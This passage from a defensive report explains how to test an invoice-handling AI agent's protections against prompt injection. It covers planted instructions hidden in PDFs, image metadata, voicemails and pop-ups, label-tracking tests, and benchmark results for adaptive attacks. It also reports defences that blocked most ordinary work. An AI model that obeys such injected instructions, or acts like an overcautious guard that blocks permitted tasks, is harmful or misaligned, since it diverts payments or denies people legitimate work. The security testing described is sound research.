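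The change takes two employees a few minutes, which is reasonable because suppliers rarely make one. If the voicemail had been fraudulent, the supplier would have denied the change in step 4 and the payment would have gone to the old account. The procedure can still fail if the fraudster also controls the supplier's phone line or works for the supplier, but the payment limits would then cap the loss.

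## Testing whether the separation holds

One unlabelled tool or unlisted decoder can defeat the company's rules without anything looking wrong. Before the agent gets real credentials, the company should attack a copy of it that uses invented suppliers and a payment service that moves no money. The tests should follow the path a stranger's file takes through the system, because an early mistake can make later results meaningless. For example, labelling a PDF's text perfectly does little good if the planner also receives images of its pages.

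### Marker instructions on every route

The company starts by planting a harmless instruction in each route in its inventory, including the PDF's hidden text, the logo's metadata and the quiet parts of the voicemail. One benchmark described in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) builds each instruction around a witness word, which almost certainly appears in the answer if the model obeys and almost never appears otherwise. The company can use a different word for each route and have each instruction also request a call to a dummy tool that only writes to a log.

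*AgentHijack* (2026), a study of hostile patches in images, measures attacks at three points: the text the model generates, the action software extracts from that text, and what the computer then does. Testing an isolated planner also requires an earlier check of whether a marker reached the planner's context. If one did, the separation has failed, even if the model ignored the instruction. Searching the logs for the witness words finds only text, so the company must also check whether the planner received any image or sound files.

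A good model ignores most markers, so the rules behind it go untested. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes this problem with WASP, a benchmark that tests web agents with fixed prompt injections, which seldom succeed. The researchers instead wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. The company can have a script request every tool from every tier, with arguments inside and outside the limits. The rules are ordinary software and should produce the same result every time, so a single forbidden call that goes through is a failure.

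### Labels after each conversion

Next, the company runs files with known labels through every conversion and hand-off and compares each output's label with the join of its sources' labels. A label that is too permissive is a security failure, and one that is too strict will block legitimate work later.

The test should cover more than copied text. TaintBench, the benchmark that Cai and colleagues built for NeuroTaint, covers thirteen kinds of flow, including paraphrases that pass through several steps, content that influences a choice without appearing in the result, and data that returns in a later session. It has separate scores for whether untrusted data reached an action and whether the action was risky. The company should also score these separately, because a test fails if the payment is correct but its label is wrong.

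The test should then delete one label, change another to "trusted", copy a genuine label from one file to another, and add an unlabelled tool. In each case, the software should refuse any consequential action that depends on the affected data.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, measured the effect of one wrong label on attack success. Their system replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders, and a quarantined model answers the planner's questions about the masked content with numbers, dates or choices from a fixed list. With correct labels, no attack succeeded. When the researchers labelled one hostile element as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17% against an undefended agent.

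Such mistakes are likely if nobody labels the pages by hand. When a model inferred the labels from each page's structure, it missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, but none on Reddit.

### Wrong values inside a correct plan

For this test, the company replaces the quarantined model with a script that returns the most damaging answer each question permits. Nikolić and colleagues similarly had a model look for ways to exploit complete control over the answers. Most of what it found would only make the agent less useful, but two attacks affected security. In one, the agent looked for a user's repository by asking about each hidden name in turn and accepting the first "yes". A false "yes" made it give someone access to the wrong repository. The researchers suggest asking about every name and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

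For the invoice agent, the script could name a different real supplier, report an amount one penny below the limit or submit the same invoice twice. Some of these payments may go through even if everything works as designed. The test fails if money goes to an account outside the register, if a payment exceeds its limit without approval, or if the agent makes a payment that the company's purchase orders should have stopped.

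### Ordinary work

A defence can stop every attack by blocking nearly everything the agent does. *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports that one defence interfered with 71.57% of harmless tool calls, and the coding agent using it completed about 1% of its ordinary tasks. Another interrupted 3.42% of harmless calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result. The company should count both interruptions and failures, because an interruption can cause delay even if the agent recovers.

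*CT0* (2026) gives another example from AgentDojo. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 of 32 to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks, so blocking attacks didn't require losing that much ordinary work.

The company should run the same week of genuine invoices twice, once with the protections on and once with them off. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting false stops, delay, human interventions, recovery and compute use alongside attack success. The company should decide before the test what results it will accept, such as no late payments and no more approvals than the clerk can properly check.

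Voicemail handling also needs tests with ordinary messages. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted written tests of tool use into speech with different voices and background noise, keeping the original correct answers. On one test set, models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. The company could similarly record messages with known amounts, varying the voices and background noise, to distinguish transcription errors from attacks.

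### What zero successes can show

Suppose every attack in a test has the same probability *p* of success, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 129 scenarios produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 2.3%. For the 24 payloads in Yocam and colleagues' study, the bound is about 12%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 scenarios with no failures.

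With very few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) tested a filter that checks an agent's clicks before they happen, using 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of unsafe behaviour on a desktop computer. The filter blocked all 7 harmful scenarios, but by the exact formula its true failure rate could still be as high as 35%. It also blocked 2 of the 6 safe scenarios, including a legitimate click on "Send", because the button looks the same whether or not the message is harmful.

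Repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one, because runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. The clean result for Opus 5's auto mode came from 72 scenarios run ten times each. It is safer to count these as 72 trials, which gives a bound of about 4%, than as 720 independent trials, which would give 0.4%.

Even that assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. They won't if the attacker adapts, dropping what fails and developing what works. wunderwuzzi's attack on auto mode succeeded at a rate far above either bound. *MUZZLE* (2026) compared fixed and adapted attacks on the same goals. WASP's fixed wording succeeded in 20% of runs, while payloads that a program had developed for the target succeeded in 86.7%.

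In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues gave attackers a description of each defence and up to ten rounds of feedback. The attackers' pop-ups looked like ordinary requests to sign in or allow notifications, and the hostile link was invisible in the screenshot. The attackers achieved their goals about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of defence and agent type. The defences were detectors, action checks and changes to the prompt, so the result doesn't measure the three designs compared here. It does show why someone who knows the company's defences should spend time trying to beat them.

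### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A test of 129 scenarios with no successful attacks can't rule out a success rate of 2.3% per email. At that rate, an attacker who sent 30 emails would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach that level after eight attempts and would be nearly 100% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

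The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks always succeeded in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% after both one attempt and 200. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The company should therefore measure repeated attempts directly and report the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

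### Attacks through screens, sound and documents

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built from imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email inbox, with the hostile instructions visible on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of email cases when the user had asked for replies, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for summaries. This result is particularly relevant to the invoice agent, because an injected request to send something may seem more plausible when an agent's job includes writing to people.

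Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, combined OSWorld's desktop with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. Their benchmark has 864 cases, with hostile text only in places where ordinary users can write. Agents usually see it in screenshots. Together with WASP, OS-Harm and the sound and PDF studies described earlier, these are the main tests of attacks through the invoice agent's kinds of input:

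| Test | How the attack arrives | What it measures | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | Pop-ups, chat messages and emails | Attempted and completed attacks, according to a vote of three models | Up to 51% completed on one platform for desktop agents, and 100% for browser agents |
| Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | Pop-ups with concealed links | Whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and completes the goal | About 92% completed by adaptive attackers |
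| WASP | Text that users post on GitLab or Reddit | Whether the agent is diverted, and whether it completes the goal | 17% completed against undefended Claude Sonnet 4, with strengthened attacks |
| RedTeamCUA | Forum posts, chat messages and shared files | Attempts, according to a model; completed attacks, according to a script | 25 of 50 selected cases for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OS-Harm | Unsafe situations during desktop tasks | Harm, according to a model | The click filter blocked 7 of 7 harmful scenarios and allowed 4 of 6 safe ones |
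| Liu and colleagues' sound tests | Commands played over a user's speech | Whether the model follows the command, according to another model | 49% on average across 11 models |
| Liu and Ming's PDF tests | Extracted text that differs from the page | Whether the model repeats planted content | 12 to 21 of 25 gaps, depending on the service |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tests use different models, attackers and definitions of success. Even within one test, the measured success rate depends on the judge. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a fixed check gave 15.4%. Liao and colleagues criticise OS-Harm's use of a model as judge, since an injection can mislead the judge too, and instead use scripts to check whether an attack succeeded.

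Equal scores can also have different causes. In the 50 RedTeamCUA cases, chosen because their attacks had worked especially often, attacks succeeded 25 times against each of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6. Sonnet 3.7 often escaped because it failed to find the page with the attack or to finish the attacker's task, while Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in all of the other 25 cases. A more capable version of Sonnet 3.7 could therefore have been less safe. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 38 of 46 cases.

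WASP's original attacks no longer work on recent models, according to Nikolić and colleagues, so a new defence can score well on the benchmark without doing anything. In *Prismata* (2026), one of WASP's attack sets succeeded once in 21 cases without the defence and never with it, a difference far too small to show whether the defence works. *MIRAGE* (2026), which generates attacks on phone agents, uses one screenshot and one action per test, so it can't show whether an agent would recover or do further damage.

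Of the three designs, only the separation of planner and reader appears to have been tested on one of these benchmarks, the strengthened version of WASP. Foerster and colleagues ran the planning methods of CaMeL and FIDES on OSWorld without the two systems' security policies or any attacker, and tested branch steering separately. No published work seems to have tested capability checks or running labels against hostile screenshots, recordings or PDFs.

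### Proofs and measurements

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dongol proved a theorem about agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If, at the first untrusted read, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, the injection can't leak anything that the task itself wouldn't reveal. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys one. It also ignores what an attacker could learn from the timing of messages.

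The theorem applies to a real agent only if the surrounding software meets seven conditions. The company can test each one:

| Condition | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A trusted interpreter runs the plan | Have a model's answer include program code, and check that the interpreter never runs it |
| Every call goes through the monitor, one at a time | Try to reach the payment service from a command line, and send two calls at once |
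| Untrusted content arrives only after the monitor has allowed the read | Check in the logs that the tools are withdrawn before the content arrives |
| Outsiders can't see the effects of a refused call | Trigger a refused email and watch a test supplier's mailbox for errors |
| Outsiders can't observe the agent's internal steps | Put a remote image in an email, and check that displaying it contacts no outside server |
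| A new session keeps nothing untrusted from the last one | Plant a word in one run and try to recover it in the next |
| Outsiders can't write to trusted sources | Log in as a supplier and try to change a record-tier field in the register |

Passing these tests makes the assumptions more credible but doesn't prove them. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as a fraudulent payment. An agent that refuses every call would satisfy the theorem, so Dongol says task completion needs a separate test.

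Testing a real system captures the effects of its bugs and forgotten labels, but only for the attacks and software versions tested. Nikolić and colleagues recorded no successful attacks across 12 attacker goals. With so few goals, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 22%, which is higher than the 17% they measured without a defence. The design itself is stronger evidence, because it keeps hostile text away from the planner as long as the labels are correct.

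The company should rerun the scripted checks after every change to its tools or policies, and the attack and ordinary-work tests whenever it changes a model, PDF reader or transcription service.
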